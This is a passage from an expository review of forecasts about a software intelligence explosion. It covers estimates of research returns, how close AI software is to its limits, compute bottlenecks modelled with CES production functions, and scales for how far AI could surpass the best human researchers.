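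Every step after the first involves judgement, and the answer is close enough to 1 for small changes to matter. The factor of 2 for abler researchers is a compromise between about 1.7, from toy experiments, and about 2.5, from studies of human productivity. Using 1.7 with the other steps unchanged lowers the final figure to about 1.0, the dividing line between speeding up and slowing down. Davidson and Houlden allow for such errors by letting *r* range from 0.4 to 3.6, with probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. That gives a 58% chance that *r* starts above 1.

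Davidson returned to the cut from 3 to 1.7 in November 2026. The cut accounts for methods that help large models most. For instance, the Transformer design behind today's language models beats the older LSTM design by a wider margin at larger scales, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Part of the measured growth in efficiency therefore came from larger training runs, and wouldn't continue if AI researchers had a fixed supply of chips.

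Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that the effect is real but probably small, because AI companies seem to compare new methods with ones at most a year or so old, and training runs don't grow very much in that time. In Davidson's invented example, a company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to match it, so the efficiency gain is about 3.3 times. At the smaller scale of the company's 2025 model, the gain would be 2.5 times, which would lower the growth rate, and therefore *r*, by about a quarter. The 2025 forecasting model cut *r* by 44% for the same reason, so if Davidson's example is realistic, its final value of 1.2 was probably too low. Only the companies have the real numbers, which Davidson has asked them to publish.

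### How nearing the limit lowers r

With *r* permanently above 1, the equations would give infinite progress in a finite time. Davidson and Houlden prevent this by subtracting the same amount from *r* each time software doubles, so that *r* reaches zero at the limit. Progress speeds up until *r* has fallen to 1 and slows down from then on. The share of the distance over which it speeds up is

1 − 1/r

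where *r* is the starting value. For their median of 1.2, that is one sixth. If the limit is 11 OOMs away, progress accelerates for a little less than 2 OOMs and decelerates over the remaining 9. With a starting value of 2.4, it would accelerate for more than 6 of the 11. A more distant limit stretches the accelerating phase in proportion, but if *r* starts below 1, there is no such phase however far away the limit is.

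The steady decline is a guess about how returns change on the way to the limit. Davidson and Houlden point out that returns could worsen long before the limit, perhaps because many of the remaining improvements need enormous experiments. Returns could also hold up until the last order of magnitude.

Even when progress speeds up in this model, it does so gradually. Doubling the number of AI researchers raises the pace by only about 23%, because researchers duplicate one another's work and share the same chips. With an *r* of 2.5, software must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles.

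### A simulated explosion

The simulation begins at full automation, which Davidson and Houlden define as replacing every human researcher at an AI company with 30 AI systems of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast. This multiplies research labour by 900 without adding any chips.

The *initial speed-up* is how many times faster software then improves than it did in 2020–2024. Several methods gave different answers. Five AI researchers guessed how much faster AI progress as a whole would become, and their answers of between 2 and 20 times had a geometric mean of 5. Software supplies about half of that progress, so Davidson and Houlden doubled the figure to 10. When the same researchers estimated each source of the speed-up separately, the equivalent figure was 28. A calculation from interviews about working with less compute gave 21. Finally, a production function like the one for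 labour and compute described earlier gave

30^0.3 × 30^0.5 ≈ 15

This formula gives extra copies less weight than extra speed, because copies get in each other's way. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8 and a range of 2 to 32. They leaned towards the low side partly because earlier, weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easiest improvements.

To estimate the distance to the limit, they assumed that training the first system able to automate AI research would take 10^28 FLOP, a tenth of the earlier figure for GPT-6. This puts the system 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) behind human learning, a gap they widened to 2–6 OOMs because both numbers are uncertain. Adding the 4–10 OOMs of possible improvement beyond the brain gives a total of 6–16 OOMs.

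They then ran the model many times, drawing each input at random from its range. In a variant, automation arrives gradually over about five years, starting from a higher *r* and further from the limit.

| Chance of at least this much progress | Sudden automation | Gradual automation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years' worth within one year | 57% | 59% |
| 10 years' worth within one year | 18% | 32% |
| 3 years' worth within four months | 41% | 48% |
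| 10 years' worth within four months | 12% | 24% |

Davidson and Houlden therefore estimate about a 60% chance of at least three years of AI progress in a single year, and about a 20% chance of at least ten. A "year" here means a year of AI progress at the recent pace, from chips and software combined. Since they attribute half of that progress to software, three years of progress in one year requires six years' worth of software improvement. If the company were also adding chips, progress would be faster.

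The estimate for three years' progress in one year looks fairly robust, because a large initial speed-up can deliver it before diminishing returns take hold. The ten-year estimate depends much more on the limit. Effective compute has recently grown by about one order of magnitude (OOM) a year, so ten years' progress needs about 10 OOMs of headroom. If only 6 remain, that much progress is impossible, however large the initial speed-up. The gradual variant raises the chance of ten years' progress in one year from 18% to 32%, so "about 20%" is hard to treat as a stable estimate.

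Other writers expect a much smaller effect. Davidson and Houlden mention that Erdil and Barnett doubt a software-only explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude. Such doubts are often based on a shortage of chips for experiments, which Davidson and Houlden's model represents only crudely.

### From orders of magnitude to years

Converting headroom into years requires a rate of progress. Effective compute for training, which reflects both more chips and better software, has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that rate, 12 OOMs correspond to 12 years of progress. Software alone has improved more slowly, and researchers disagree about how much more slowly.

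Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. They began by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability, which gets round the saturation of individual tests. Next they looked at three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Within each family, the models share the same methods but differ in size, so the differences between them show how much extra compute helps. An increase of one in the natural logarithm of training compute added an average of 0.168 points to capability. At the frontier, models with the same compute were improving by 0.297 points a year, so the yearly saving was

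e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

At that rate, 12 orders of magnitude would take about 15 years (12 / log10(6)). When Ho and colleagues tracked only the models with the best algorithms at each date, whether or not they were the most capable, they found a ninefold gain per year.

The estimate depends heavily on which model family is used to value extra compute. Using LLaMA 2 gives a gain of 4 times a year, while using LLaMA 3.1 gives 20 times. Across all three families, the plausible values range from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

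| Estimate | Gain per year | Years for 12 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, training of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 27 |
| Eth and Davidson, allowing for later improvements | 4× | 20 |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6× | 15 |
| Ho and colleagues, best algorithms | 9× | 13 |
| Effective compute, including more chips | 10× | 12 |

Small models appear to have improved more slowly. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined each year's public training methods with each year's public data, from 2019 to 2025, and trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP. Over the period, better data made training 12 times more efficient and better methods made it 3.7 times more efficient. Together, these gains multiply to about 44 times in six years, or 1.9 times a year. At that pace, 12 OOMs of progress would take more than forty years. Frontier companies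 are probably improving a good deal faster, because they also have private methods and data, and because some improvements work only at large scale.

Data's prominence in this result fits Forethought's list, in which three of the seven gains come from more, more relevant or better data. It also raises the question of whether the gains can continue on a fixed set of chips, since producing better data may take a lot of compute. Davidson and Houlden give this as a reason their model could be too optimistic.

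These estimates are all in years of progress at the recent pace. If software improved eight times as fast after full automation and never slowed, it would make 15 years' worth of progress in a little under two years.

### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Outsiders have to guess how much computation companies use, so it is hard for them to separate the effects of better software from those of more chips. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, gave rare information from inside a company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He wrote that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

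In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) writes that the figure also covers the later stages of training. Another user pointed out in a reply that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more.

Kaplan's statement affects the Davidson and Houlden model, which assumed that software supplied half of recent progress. If software supplied three quarters, three years of overall progress would take four years' worth of software improvement instead of six, and a burst of three years' overall progress would be more likely.

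The amount of compute, however, suggests that less room is left. Davidson and Houlden expected the first system that could fully automate AI research to need 10^28 FLOP, but Anthropic's 2026 models already do a substantial share of its research with less than a hundredth of that. If full automation came at 10^26 FLOP, the gap to human learning would be 2 OOMs, and the middle of the range for the total distance would drop from 11 OOMs to 9. It would drop because companies had already covered more of the distance to the limit, not because the limit was lower.

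### How much evidence there is for the limit

Most of the figures for gains beyond the brain began as guesses in conversation. Davidson interviewed people about how learning could become more efficient than the brain's and how large each gain might be, then asked reviewers to look over the results. One reviewer suggested that the learning algorithm could be fundamentally improved further. Davidson agreed and added this to the list, with an estimated gain of 3–30 times.

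Critics objected that this is almost no evidence, because the argument gives no reason for the last gain to stop at 30 times rather than 300 or 3 million, and the known laws of physics hardly constrain it. They also worried that the equations and simulations would make the forecast look better founded than it is. The distance to the limit largely determines whether the model produces modest or overwhelming progress, so a forecast based on a guess at that distance is itself close to a guess.

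A related complaint is that the range of 6 to 16 OOMs is too narrow. Someone who doesn't know where the limit lies should take much larger distances seriously, and so give more weight to the most extreme explosions. Davidson and Houlden's method supports this complaint. They multiplied their upper figures to get 14 OOMs beyond the brain, then cut this to 10 largely because it seemed too high, even though they wrote that some individual gains could plausibly exceed their upper figures.

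Davidson accepted much of the criticism, including that the simulation probably understated the uncertainty about the limit. Forethought added warnings to the paper that the estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork. But Davidson argued that the paper did contain some evidence about how far progress could go. The comparison with human learning could have shown a much larger or smaller gap. Readers can check the reasoning behind some of the other gains, such as the one based on the brain's shortage of data. The interviews turned up several large improvements on the brain, when they might have turned up none. And 10 OOMs is a lot compared with the efficiency gains that AI researchers have achieved so far. On the GPT-2 measure mentioned earlier, the 700-fold gain since 2019 is just under 3 OOMs.

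These replies support the lower end of the range better than the upper end. People learn, so if the brain uses about 10^24 FLOP in a lifetime, at least the first few OOMs are physically possible. It is less certain that engineers can reach them on existing chips. Above the brain's level, the argument gives good reasons to expect some further gain but hardly any reason to prefer 10 OOMs to 5 or 20. Davidson also defended the simulation on the grounds that anyone who prefers a different limit can enter it and see what changes. He thought a week of research and expert interviews could improve the estimate substantially.

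## 2025: whether scarce computing power sets a lower ceiling

Even if AI software could improve a trillionfold, a company might achieve little of that improvement with the chips it has, because testing each idea takes computing power. A huge workforce of AI researchers would soon have more ideas than the company could test. The company could plan its experiments more carefully, but once each one was as informative as possible, more thinking would hardly help. Progress would then slow, because later discoveries usually take more experiments than early ones.

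Erdil and Barnett made this objection in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). Of the kinds of software Epoch had studied, AI had the fastest growth in both experiment compute and efficiency, each about three- to fourfold a year. This match suggests that experiments matter but, as Erdil and Barnett admit, doesn't show whether better researchers could manage with fewer. They add that science didn't speed up dramatically even though programmers have automated much of the coding in research, first with software libraries and then with AI. This is weak evidence that chips limit research, since people were still doing the rest of the work and may have been the bottleneck.

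### A formula with a maximum speed

In the simple production function used so far, labour^0.5 × compute^0.5, enough labour can produce any speed. Economists have a more general formula for inputs that can't fully replace each other, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

progress = [α × compute^ρ + (1 − α) × labour^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The number α sets how much compute matters at present compared with labour. When α is 0.5, one per cent more of either helps equally. The substitution parameter ρ (rho) describes how easily one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are interchangeable, and as ρ approaches 0 the formula becomes the simple one above. When ρ is negative, progress requires both inputs, and a shortage of chips limits it however much labour there is.

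Forethought worked through the case of ρ = −0.2 and α = 0.5. Set labour and compute to 1 today, so that progress is also 1, then increase labour while compute stays the same. The compute term remains 0.5. The labour term shrinks, because its exponent is negative, and with a thousand times the labour it is about 0.126:

(0.5 + 0.126)^(−5) ≈ 10

With unlimited labour, the second term disappears:

0.5^(−5) = 32

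No number of researchers, however brilliant, could make software improve more than 32 times as fast as it does now. The maximum changes quickly with ρ:

| ρ | 10× labour | 1,000× labour | 100,000× labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no maximum |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

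Erdil and Barnett knew of no good estimate of substitutability for AI research, so they used one for labour and capital in US manufacturing. Economists often state substitutability as an elasticity, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1 − ρ), so a σ below 1 means that ρ is negative. Oberfield and Raval had estimated a σ of 0.7 for manufacturing, which makes ρ about −0.4 and the maximum speed about six times today's. Erdil and Barnett therefore doubted that software alone could sustain an acceleration for even a tenfold gain in efficiency. Forethought couldn't reconstruct the tenfold figure, but agreed that a maximum of six would rule out very fast progress. Forethought reports that estimates of ρ from the wider economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the maximum anywhere from about 2 to 100.

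The maximum speed, α^(1/ρ), is very sensitive to α when ρ is close to zero, though Forethought treated α as less important than ρ. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that chips take 59–75% of AI companies' research money, with a central figure of two thirds. If companies spend sensibly in a competitive market, α should be about equal to that share. With ρ still at −0.2, raising α from one half to two thirds cuts the maximum speed from 32 to less than 8. A researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team, quoted in Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, guessed that ten times the compute might make the programme five times faster. That implies an exponent of 0.7 for compute, close to Ho and Whitfill's figure.

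### Replies to the objection

Data from factories may be a poor guide to AI research. Economists usually estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, but an AI company might multiply its research labour by thousands. The data also cover firms hiring more workers, whereas AI researchers could become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Estimates over longer periods tend to put ρ closer to zero. The economist Chad Jones has suggested that firms need time to invent ways of working that suit a new balance of inputs. Forethought thinks very fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks, though this assumes they could find better ways of working without running many experiments.

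Better researchers could also get more from the same chips by designing experiments well and stopping hopeless ones early. *TasteVal* (2026) provides some direct evidence for this. It tests how well AI systems choose experiments and measures how much more they get from the same experiment compute. Anthropic's Opus 5.0 used experiment compute more efficiently when it spent more computation on reasoning. Going from its maximum setting to an even more expensive set-up made it 1.38 times as efficient, for 53% more total cost, but the margin of error runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so this step may have gained nothing.

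Experiments can also come to need less computing power. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* notes that past improvements made experiments and training runs more efficient. This undermines the assumption that an essential input is fixed.

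A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to a company's largest training runs are useful, and that better algorithms don't change how many of those it can run. Forethought replies that algorithms kept improving over the past ten years even though the world's capacity for such experiments fell, as the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. But the number of such experiments each leading company could run may have held steady. If a company spends half as much on experiments as on its main training run, it can afford 500 experiments at a thousandth of that run's size, whether the run costs $1 million or $100 million.

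The history of algorithms gives the sceptics some support. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a team at the University of Chicago's XLab reports that researchers needed a lot of compute to develop and validate the largest past advances, and couldn't simply scale them up from smaller versions. AI systems doing careful research might find signs of such an advance at a smaller scale than people did, but it would be odd to count on that, since the largest gains have needed the most compute.

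A company might also switch to work that needs fewer chips, such as building better tools around a finished model. In the CES formula, the scarcest input limits the progress of research. Forethought thinks there may instead be several ways to make progress, only one of which has to work. The objection would then hold only if a shortage of chips blocked all of them. But a method that needs few chips can produce a long acceleration only if it has enough room for improvement, and Forethought doesn't estimate how much room there is.

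Forethought's last argument starts from the maximum speed and infers ρ from it. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour, Forethought judged a maximum below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, which led it to put ρ between −0.2 and 0. This will persuade someone who shares the intuition, but it is hardly independent evidence, and Forethought concedes that a sceptic could accept a low maximum.

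Forethought gave a 10–40% chance that effective training compute would grow by at least five orders of magnitude within a year without new hardware. It concluded that compute would probably not hold back an acceleration until its later stages, but the early stages are shorter than this suggests. At a thousand times today's labour, the two ends of Forethought's range for ρ already give speeds as different as 10 and 32 times today's.

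### Estimates from AI companies' own data

The formula is symmetrical, so it can be tested against the companies' past spending. Chips have become much cheaper relative to researchers. If the two were poor substitutes, companies would have had little use for extra chips without more researchers, and the share of their research money spent on chips should have shrunk.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) collected 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. The companies were OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. They measured how research compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute. If a 1% rise in the relative wage goes with 2% more compute per employee, σ is 2.

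Their first model gave a σ of 2.58. This is well above 1, which would mean that labour could easily replace compute and that there would be no maximum speed. Their second model replaced raw compute with the number of experiments close to the size of the largest training runs, and gave a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

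The two models give opposite answers from the same history because one treats compute as the input and the other treats near-frontier experiments as the input. The price of a unit of compute fell, and companies bought so much more that its share of spending grew, as one would expect if compute can replace labour. But training runs also became much larger, so the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, which suggests that they couldn't do without them.

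Whitfill and Wu distrust both results. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments each company could run never changed. That number is one of the inputs to the second model, so they note that the second estimate could be badly wrong. Their staff numbers include people who don't do research, and they had to piece together many of the wages from job advertisements and salary websites. A later estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, is that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs 10%, a ratio of nine to one where Whitfill and Wu had assumed one to three. An error in the ratio wouldn't bias their results if it stayed the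 same every year, but such a large discrepancy gives little reason to assume that it did.

The first result is also less stable than it looks. Whitfill and Wu say their checks gave qualitatively similar answers, but when they calculated the price of compute differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. That is below the dividing line of 1, but too close to 1 to tell apart from it. Taken literally, and with α at 0.5, a σ of 0.89 would limit progress to about 330 times today's speed. By September 2026, the two had co-written a paper with Cunningham and colleagues that calls Whitfill and Wu's earlier findings inconclusive.

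Scarce chips can also prevent an explosion without setting a maximum speed. Ho and Whitfill used OpenAI's growth in compute and staff to estimate the returns to research, *r*, at about 0.96, just below the 1 needed for software progress to keep accelerating. Both inputs were growing during that period. If only labour grows and compute provides two thirds of research output, *r* falls by two thirds, to about 0.32. Their estimates from counts of published papers, between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI, fall to between 0.4 and 0.63. Davidson and Houlden had cut *r* only from 4 to 3 for much the same reason. Ho and Whitfill warn that their inputs leave out ideas borrowed from universities, so the true returns may be higher.

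### Five researchers consider 900 times the labour

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. They considered the scenario that Davidson and Houlden later simulated, in which each employee has 30 AI copies that think 30 times as fast. In the interview version, though, compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its usual rate, and the copies would run on extra chips.

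Most of the five expected the time experiments take to be the main constraint. One said their company already had experiments queued for chips. The individual answers show more disagreement than the overall range of 2 to 20 times. The table lists speed-ups calculated from their answers about how long a given amount of progress would take.

| Researcher | Speed-up of AI progress overall | Speed-up from smaller experiments | Speed-up from better use of staff and chips |
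|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5× for the first 3 years' progress; 2–2.5× for 10; 3× for 30 | 5% | 20% |
| 2 | 3.3× for 5 years' progress | more than from fixing all bugs (1.5–2×) | about the same as from fixing all bugs |
| 3 | 20× for 60 years' progress | 10× | 10–100× |
| 4 | 10× for 3 years' progress; 2.5–3.3× for 10 | "massively" faster | very little |
| 5 | 3× for 3 years' progress; 5–10× for 10 | 15–20% | 5% |

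They disagreed most about how much waste there was to remove. One argued that companies already use their chips very efficiently, especially in large experiments. Another thought poor communication and conflicting incentives wasted so much effort that a company of well-coordinated AI copies could gain enormously. One thought good researchers were already about as good at choosing experiments as anyone could be, because results are noisy and past experiments are little help in deciding what to try next. Another suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value, and that AI researchers would find more of them.

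The researchers also disagreed about small experiments. These need little computing power and take mostly coding time, so abundant labour would allow many more of them. But some methods don't work on small models. One researcher gave the example of training on people's ratings of a model's answers, which helps GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have helped GPT-2.

The researchers also differed on how the speed-up would change over time. The fourth expected three years' worth of progress in under four months, but expected the next seven years' worth to take about three years, only two or three times the normal pace. The fifth expected those seven years' worth to take a year at most. In the interviews, one researcher predicted diminishing returns once the readily available improvements ran out, unless compute grew to match. Another thought progress would speed up, because the field was likely to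 find a new paradigm like the Transformer within three to ten years and abundant labour would greatly speed up the search.

The interviewers questioned five researchers from their own professional networks in March 2024, and Forethought thinks these five probably expected faster progress than most researchers. Some of their estimates are hard to reconcile. The fifth researcher expected progress to be at least three times as fast, but that person's estimates of the separate gains, including those from fewer bugs and better-designed experiments, multiply to only about 1.5 times.

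Their answers can't settle the value of ρ either. For 900 times the labour, the CES formula with ρ at −0.2 and α at 0.5 gives about the tenfold speed-up of software that Davidson and Houlden derived from these interviews. The simple formula with no maximum gives nearly the same result if labour has an exponent of one third:

900^(1/3) ≈ 9.7

The two formulas' predictions diverge only when there is much more labour. A millionfold increase in labour would make progress 24 times as fast under the first and 100 times as fast under the second.

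### Why this ceiling limits speed

AI software can still eventually reach its limit if there is a maximum speed at which it can improve. Suppose efficiency normally triples each year and could improve by 12 orders of magnitude. The full improvement would take about 25 years at the normal pace, a little over four years at six times that pace, and less than ten months at 32 times. All these times could be much longer on a fixed set of chips, because later discoveries may need more experiments.

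In the CES formula, doubling compute doubles the maximum speed, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year. A company whose compute grew at that rate could raise its maximum from six times today's speed to about 20 times within a year. But if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, the new chips would go into bigger experiments and the maximum would hardly rise. Erdil and Barnett expect that companies short of compute will have to wait for more chips. AI could shorten the wait, but only if companies used it throughout the semiconductor supply chain and perhaps in much of the rest of the economy.

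### What would tell the two sides apart

The most direct test would give research teams the same chips but very different amounts of labour, and check whether progress levels off as labour increases. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly assigning researchers and experiment compute to teams. This would be expensive, so they also propose using AI labour in place of people. Their cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

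Such a survey could show how much each input matters now, but doubling labour is far too small a change to reveal a maximum speed. With α at 0.5, doubling labour would speed up progress by 41% if ρ is 0 and by 38% if ρ is −0.4, and no manager could tell these apart. A hundredfold increase in labour would separate them, because progress would be ten times as fast if ρ is 0 and about four times as fast if ρ is −0.4.

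Copies of an AI system could supply that much labour. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a LessWrong post, argues that experiments in the next year or two are unlikely to settle the dispute. Today's systems probably can't do all of AI research alone, so their returns will diminish even if later systems that could do all of it would set off an explosion. A levelling-off might therefore reflect a shortage of judgement, which more capable AI could fix, much more than a shortage of chips.

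The two sides also disagree about whether useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes from the limited data that a software-driven intelligence explosion isn't possible if they must, but finds it unclear whether that is the case. Ho and Whitfill propose testing how well algorithms that succeed in small training runs work in large ones. The case for a low ceiling would be much weaker if small tests kept identifying the best methods as models grew, but the sceptics would probably be right if the smallest informative test grew as fast as the models. Only a few companies have enough chips to extend the test to the largest models.

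Companies could publish useful evidence without running new experiments. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track how they divide their compute between uses, what share of research spending goes to capital such as chips, and how many researchers they employ. Whitfill and Wu's results depended on these figures, which they had to assume or estimate.

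## 2025: how far above the best human researchers AI could go

A company short of chips could still speed up its research by choosing better experiments. How much this helps depends on how far AI can surpass the best human researchers. That is hard to picture in terms of effective compute, since hardly anyone knows intuitively what a millionfold increase would do for a researcher. In 2025 a few forecasters therefore tried to express the room for improvement in units of human ability.

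### Ranks and standard deviations

Ryan Greenblatt proposed two scales in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*. Greenblatt's median guess was that software would improve by about 6 orders of magnitude (OOMs) in the first year after full automation of AI research, if a company went as fast as it could. The company could use the better software to run more copies of its AI, run each copy faster, or build a more capable system. Greenblatt assumed it would do some of each, with every OOM bringing 3 times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed and a step up in ability.

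The first scale measures that step by rank. Moving from the 1,000th-best software engineer in the world to the 100th-best is a tenfold improvement, and Greenblatt guessed that each OOM brings a twentyfold improvement. Beyond first place, the scale uses imaginary Earths, so a tenfold improvement on the best engineer alive would be the best engineer from ten Earths.

The second scale uses standard deviations (SDs), which measure how widely a group spreads around its average. If ability follows a bell curve, someone one SD above the median beats 84% of the group, and someone two SDs above beats 98%. On this scale Greenblatt guessed that each OOM adds about 1.2 SDs, "with huge error bars". In a profession of two million people, the two scales correspond like this:

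| SDs above the median | Position in the profession |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000th |
| 1 | about 300,000th |
| 2 | about 50,000th |
| 3 | about 2,700th |
| 4 | 63rd |
| 5 | best of 2 Earths |
| 6 | best of 500 Earths |
| 7 | best of 400,000 Earths |

### Why about one SD per OOM

The main evidence comes from exams with known human scores. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 1.2 SDs on the entrance test for American law schools, 0.5 on the SAT, 1.0 and 1.4 on two parts of the GRE, and 1.9 on a calculus exam, an average of 1.2 SDs. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, or 1 to 1.5 OOMs, which gives 0.8 to 1.2 SDs per OOM. OpenAI's reasoning models fit the same pattern. On competitive programming and a mathematics contest, o1 was about one SD better than o1-preview, and o3 about one SD better than o1. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times the compute of o1, and Greenblatt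 guesses that the step from o1-preview to o1 was about as large.

These spreads are among people who sit exams, a much less select group than AI researchers. If researchers differ less from one another, one SD among exam candidates could be a larger difference in ability than one SD among researchers. Greenblatt thinks this matters little compared with the other sources of error.

Two other comparisons give higher numbers. People's brains vary in volume by about 12% per SD, so a tenfold larger brain would be about 20 SDs above average, and each SD of volume goes with about 0.3 SDs of IQ:

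20 × 0.3 = 6 SDs

But a network ten times larger would also need about ten times the data, so the comparison might cover two OOMs of training compute, which would lower the figure to 3 SDs per OOM. Both figures extrapolate a weak correlation far beyond the range of real brains. Part of the correlation may also come from ageing or harmful mutations, which could shrink the brain and lower IQ separately.

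The other comparison is with AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, it improved from about the level of the 1,000th-best human to somewhat above the best. It gained about 1.9 SDs from slightly less than three times the compute, or around 4 SDs per tenfold increase in compute. But progress within a single run can be misleadingly fast, and the final version seems to have needed more compute to pass the same levels. Greenblatt thinks the figure might be closer to 1 SD if the program couldn't search through possible moves while playing.

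### What six OOMs would buy

On these assumptions, 6 OOMs give

3^6 ≈ 730 times as many copies

1.25^6 ≈ 3.8 times the speed

1.2 × 6 = 7.2 SDs of extra ability

Greenblatt starts with an AI company that can run 20,000 copies of its AI, each working 50 times as fast as a person and about as good as the tenth-best AI researcher in the world. The factor of 50 is rounded down from 60, which comes from multiplying the gains from round-the-clock work (3 times), faster thinking (5 times), better coordination (2 times) and flexible use of smaller, faster models (2 times). A year later, the company would have about 15 million copies running at 190 times human speed, which could do as much work as nearly three billion people. Greenblatt rounds these figures up and gets four billion.

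The starting system is about half an SD below the best human at AI research and one SD below the best in other sciences. Adding 7.2 SDs puts it between 6 and 7 SDs above the best human. Greenblatt rounds this to 6, which is more than the gap between the median member of a large profession and its best.

Greenblatt also offers a method that avoids effective compute. It assumes AI takes two years to go from the level of a company's median employee to that of its best few researchers, a gap of about 3 SDs. If the first year after full automation brings five years' worth of progress, AI should cross another 2.5 such gaps, or 7.5 SDs. This is close to 7.2, but the two years and the five years are both assumptions, so the agreement proves little. With three years per gap, the same calculation gives 5 SDs.

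### Where the two scales part

Ranks and SDs agree fairly well among strong human professionals. Going from 2 to 3 SDs above the median improves a person's rank by a factor of about 18, close to the twentyfold step in Greenblatt's first scale. But the factor grows with each further SD, to about 43 from 3 to 4 SDs and more than 100 from 4 to 5.

The difference between the two scales becomes enormous after 6 OOMs. Starting from tenth place, the rank scale puts the AI level with the best researcher from about six million Earths. The SD scale puts it about 11 SDs above the median, and finding such a person would take roughly 3 × 10^21 Earths. Greenblatt suspects that human variation runs out somewhere between 7 and 9 SDs, in which case no number of Earths would be enough. Being 11 SDs above the median would then mean having more of whatever underlying quality makes people differ than any human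 brain could have.

Greenblatt prefers standard deviations (SDs) overall but expects that scale to predict too much progress around the level of the best humans, where past AI systems improved more slowly. Ranks probably work better there but become too cautious further up. In Greenblatt's example, the best Go program anyone could train with 10^25 FLOP might be 3 to 8 orders of magnitude (OOMs) past the point where programs overtook people, and Greenblatt thinks it would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. The rank scale would make it equal to the best player from only 8,000 Earths at 3 OOMs, but from 26 billion Earths at 8 OOMs. The example is therefore evidence against ranks only if the program is less than about 7 OOMs ahead.

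Neither scale measures how useful the extra ability would be. Greenblatt points out that the best researchers at AI companies seem to achieve much more than the median ones, so returns don't appear to be shrinking near the top. But six SDs further up is a larger step than all the variation anyone has observed, and returns could fall sharply just beyond the best humans without this being visible among people today.

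### Turning ability into research taste

Converting standard deviations into research speed requires an estimate of how much better judgement speeds up research. For *Takeoff Forecast*, written for the AI 2027 scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) asked friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there, compared with everyone being as good as the median. Eight people answered between November 2024 and March 2025, and their median estimate was 6.25 times. For choosing and interpreting experiments alone, excluding engineering, it was 3.25 times.

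The forecast then extended the 3.25 figure beyond the human range. Its "superintelligent AI researcher" is above the best human by twice the median-to-best gap, so Kokotajlo and Lifland squared 3.25 to get a further speed-up of about ten times. They applied this to a system that already made software improve 25 times as fast as people alone could, which brought the total to 250 times as fast.

Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, replaced this calculation in December 2025 with a larger one, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). It multiplies two quantities:

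research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Throughput depends on coding labour and experiment compute, and scarce chips hold it back. Taste is how much a company learns from each experiment. The median researcher has a taste of 1, and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about three SDs higher, has a taste of 3.7. Each SD multiplies taste by the same factor, roughly 1.5, and the model continues this pattern above the best humans. For an AI nine SDs above the median,

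3.7^(9/3) ≈ 50

Using the more exact figure of 3.1 SDs for the 99.9th percentile lowers the answer to about 45. Nine SDs is above the best human by twice the gap between the median and the best human. That is the same level as the superintelligent researcher in the earlier forecast, and about as far above people as Greenblatt's AI after 6 OOMs. On this scale, such a system learns about 14 times as much from each experiment as the best human does.

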